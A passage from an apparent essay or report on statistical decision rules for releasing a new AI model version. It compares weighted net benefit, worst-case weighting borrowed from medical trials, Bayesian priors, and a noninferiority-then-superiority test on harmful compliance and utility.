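To calculate a **weighted net benefit**, the developers add up the benefits and harms of release, using weights they choose in advance. If 1 in 1,000 real requests is harmful, as in the earlier example, then per million requests the new version would prevent an estimated 8 harmful answers and complete about 80,000 more benign tasks. Both are improvements, so the estimated total is positive at any weight. Its 95% interval stays above zero if one harmful answer is counted as no worse than about 11,000 failed tasks.

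Whether that is enough depends on how serious the harmful answers are. The rule's weakness would be clearer if harm had *risen* by 0.8 points. The estimated total would still favour release unless the developers considered one harmful answer worse than about 10,000 failed tasks, and someone who wanted to release the model could choose a lower number.

Li and colleagues address a similar problem in medical trials. They use "net benefit" in a different sense, comparing pairs of patients on ranked outcomes instead of adding weighted totals, and the result can depend on the ranking. In one example, the net benefit is 0.08 under one reasonable ranking and −0.02 under another, so the average is positive although one ranking favours the control. In simulations where the rankings disagreed like this, a test based on a single ranking still declared a benefit in 20% to 37% of trials. They propose reporting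 the worst result among all the rankings that the plan allows. AI developers could do the same with weights, and release a model only if the total is positive at every weight a reasonable critic might choose.

Under a Bayesian decision rule, the developers combine the test results with their prior beliefs and choose the action with the best expected outcome. With a flat prior, which favours no particular value, the new version has about an 85% chance of being less harmful. The expected changes in both harm and utility are favourable, so the developers would release it however they weighed harm against utility.

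Suppose that earlier upgrades usually raised harmful compliance by about 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Using that history as the prior lowers the chance that the new version is less harmful to about 34%. The expected change becomes an increase of 0.25 points, or between 2 and 3 more harmful answers per million requests. Under the rule, the developer would still release the new version unless one harmful answer is worse than about 32,000 failed tasks. A Bayesian rule is a good way to use past experience, but a developer with a stake in the result should not choose both the prior and the weights in private. The rule also doesn't by itself limit how often harmful models are released.

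The strict gate is the wrong requirement for this model. The version's main appeal is its usefulness, so the developers could have planned a noninferiority test on harm, followed by a superiority test on utility. With a harm margin of 1 point, or at most 10 extra harmful answers per million requests, the version would have passed both tests. The margin still limits harm regardless of any gain in utility, and the developers do not have to agree on an exact exchange rate between the two. They have to choose this design before the test, because the gate exists to prevent convenient choices such as switching designs after the version has failed.
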